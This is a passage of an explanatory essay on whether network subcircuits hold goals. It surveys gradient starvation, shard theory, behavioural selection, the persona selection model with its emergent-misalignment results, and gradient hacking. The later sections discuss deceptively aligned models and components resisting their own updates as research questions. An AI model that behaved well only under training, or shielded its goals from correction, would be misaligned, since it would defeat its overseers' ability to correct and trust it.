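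When both training objects were red, the agent's preference for red grew, and it valued the second object's shape much less than an agent trained only on that object did. Preferences for features that appeared only in the first stage mostly persisted through the second.

Brown and Young reproduce this with a model in which an object's value V is the sum of the values of its features. The probability p of going to the object is 1/(1 + e^(−V)). In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training on an object changes the value of each of its features at the rate

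(1 − τV) × p × (1 − p)

where τ is a constant. The push depends on the total value, not on the feature's own value, and it stops when V reaches 1/τ. If 1/τ = 4 and all values start at zero, the final values are:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

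After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more, which is split equally between red and the cross shape. The value of the diamond shape stays at 2 because the second stage gives it no gradient. This is gradient starvation, but among features of a goal rather than features of an image.

Brown and Young say their results are consistent with gradient starvation, but also with a general loss of the ability to learn after long training. A general loss should weaken the second object's features whether or not the two objects share a feature. The order of training had a strong effect only when they did, which favors starvation. Also, in some runs the agent already pursued one of the new target's features, so its performance didn't drop when the target changed and little error was left to learn from.

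Still, Brown and Young inferred all this from behaviour, with one random seed per agent, and didn't measure the gradient. The features could all have been stored in the same weights. The order of training also explains little of the overall variation. A version of the model that ignored the order fitted almost as well (an average error of 0.153 compared with 0.151), while one that ignored the first stage had an error of 0.204.

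### Shard theory

Shard theory is the position that comes closest to attributing goals to subcircuits. The overview essay *Shard Theory* defines a shard as a computation that activates in particular contexts and steers behaviour. Its main example is a baby that happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The reward strengthens whatever computations were active just before, including one that makes the baby reach for red discs. That computation then leads to more lollipops and is strengthened again. Over time, simple shards join into larger ones that respond to more situations.

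According to the essay, simple shards are fixed responses to a cue, but large ones can become intelligent enough to bargain. For example, someone who dislikes their own egoism turns down a top law school because studying there would strengthen it. On this account, the person's other shards combine their influence to avoid a future in which the egoistic shard grows.

We can check part of this against the policy gradient. Suppose each shard gives every possible action a score, its bid, and has an activation that depends on the situation. The logit of an action is the sum over shards of activation times bid. After the agent takes an action, the push on a shard's bid for it is

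advantage × shard's activation × (1 − probability of the action)

Suppose a cheese shard has an activation of 0.9 and a corner shard 0.3. With an advantage of 1 and an action probability of 0.5, the pushes are 0.45 and 0.15. Each shard therefore learns most when it is active, as the theory predicts. When the action's probability reaches 0.99, the pushes drop to 0.009 and 0.003. The shards share one error, so when one shard reduces it, the other has less to learn from.

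The activations also change: a shard becomes more active in that situation if it gave the rewarded action a higher bid than it gave the agent's actions on average. This is the reinforcement the theory describes. But the formula for the bids applies equally to a shard that had opposed the action. Training therefore not only selects between rival shards but also makes them more alike in situations where both are active. Shards are more likely to stay distinct if they are rarely active together.

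The theory also assumes that a network contains fairly separate parts, each of which favors certain actions. A network could instead work out what the situation calls for and then compute only that action, in which case any competition would be between interpretations of the situation. Or its circuits could be so entangled that every reward changes all of them a little. The heads that Li and Subramani found in circuits for unrelated tasks are some evidence of entanglement, though their circuits of single neurons were more specific.

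Another objection is that if a network also learns to predict what it will see, a circuit that recognizes diamonds may survive just because it helps with those predictions. Finding the circuit after training wouldn't show that reward had reinforced it, or that the network values diamonds.

The maze network fits the theory's claim about several context-bound targets, but the claim that shards bargain with each other has no comparable support. To bargain, a shard would have to represent what another shard is likely to do, and none of the experiments above found anything like that in a network. *Shard Theory* calls the theory a research program that will probably not work out, and admits that the theory can't explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes.

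### Selection by behaviour

The behavioral selection model assumes less about what is inside the network. It starts with "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what an AI does, and predicts that a pattern will spread if the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being selected. One could measure a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities of the AI's actions change.

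Three kinds of motivation can do equally well under this kind of selection. One is to seek reward, or something close to it. Another is to seek some distant outcome and earn reward to gain the influence needed to bring it about. The last is a collection of narrow motives that happens to earn the maximum reward on the training tasks. All three produce the same behaviour in training but could lead to different behaviour afterwards, so selection alone doesn't determine which one a model acquires. That also depends on other factors, such as which motivation is simplest to represent or fastest to compute.

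The model doesn't settle the third step either, because its definition of motivation covers almost anything, and even placing a closing bracket after an opening one would qualify. The model describes how behaviour depends on the situation and doesn't imply that any part of the network holds a belief or a desire.

The model also mostly ignores the order in which things are learned. A pattern that would earn the highest reward may never develop if another pattern has already removed the gradient signal that would train it. In Brown and Young's agents, the preference for red largely removed this signal. The model's proponents accept that it would be much less useful if training were strongly path-dependent. In 2026 they added that it leaves out the effect of an AI's reflection on its motives, which might be the main influence.

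### Goals that belong to a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, attributes goals to a simulated character instead of to parts of the network. According to the paper, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because it has to predict what they write. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. We can then describe the Assistant as having goals, as we would a character in a novel, without attributing those goals to the network that produces it.

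Much of the evidence comes from models generalizing in surprising ways. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code. The persona account explains both results, since slipping flaws into someone's code suggests malice, but writing them on request doesn't. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the broader misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data.

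These results suggest that a narrow training signal can change a representation that many behaviours share. The code examples could strengthen a character that the network was already able to simulate, including that character's other traits, without having to build a harmful goal in one component.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. One possibility they consider is that a model learns to switch between characters according to which one keeps the user engaged. The system as a whole would then seek engagement even if none of its characters did, and the switching mechanism would come close to being a part with its own goal. They expect such a mechanism to be simple, to have a goal that is easy to predict from the training, and to generalize poorly to unfamiliar situations.

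One experiment suggests that a model's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes. In one example, it assigned a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. It consistently favored the preferred task's outcome across 50 variants, while the model before post-training typically gave the two outcomes similar probabilities. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters it simulates, but the experiment doesn't establish which.

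Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, as in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues therefore think their account could become less complete as post-training grows, though they hadn't noticed this happening in 2025.

### Could a part resist its own updates?

If part of a network did acquire a goal, could it protect that goal from further training? Evan Hubinger's essay *Gradient hacking* (2019) uses that term for a model that deliberately behaves so that gradient descent updates it in a particular direction. The model he describes is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well in training only because this serves a different goal. Gradient hacking therefore presupposes all four steps and also requires the model to understand how it is being trained.

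The main argument against it uses only first derivatives. If a component raises the loss, gradient descent adjusts the weights through which it does so to reduce its effect. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) points out that the same update changes the component's internal weights, the connections into and out of it, and the later weights that respond to it. Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient, so a component can't offset a higher loss now with a lower one later. A large loss further away in weight space can't prevent an update either, because the current gradient doesn't reflect it.

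One reply is that a harmful component could survive where the loss surface is very flat. Conjecture accepts that this could last for a whole training run, and that clipping large gradients or averaging over a batch could also weaken the correction. But if the surface is flat because the component hardly affects the training loss, the component survives without resisting correction, as many leftover weights do. The risk is then that it becomes active on inputs that training didn't cover.

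Another reply is that a harmful part may be entangled with useful ones. The gradient on a shared weight is the sum of contributions from all the circuits that use it, so the weight can grow even if one of those circuits does harm. But weights used only by the harmful circuit still shrink. *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, which summarizes a group's attempt to build an example of gradient hacking, considers whether a useful part could keep training from changing another part. It concludes that this arrangement is unstable, because the useful part may work better if the other one changes.

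The group produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. In a comment on *Gradient hacking*, another researcher describes an earlier attempt to make a deliberate error in a digit classifier survive further training. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the error, though the researcher hadn't tried very hard to protect it. These failures are weak evidence, since a capable model might find a method that a few people working by hand did not. But any mechanism a model used to protect its goal would consist of weights that training also changes, and nobody has shown how it could last.

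Conjecture's argument covers only training on a fixed supply of independent examples. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs determine what it learns from next, so it can affect its updates by what it does or avoids doing. This can happen without the model having a goal, as it did with the models that learned to copy hints.
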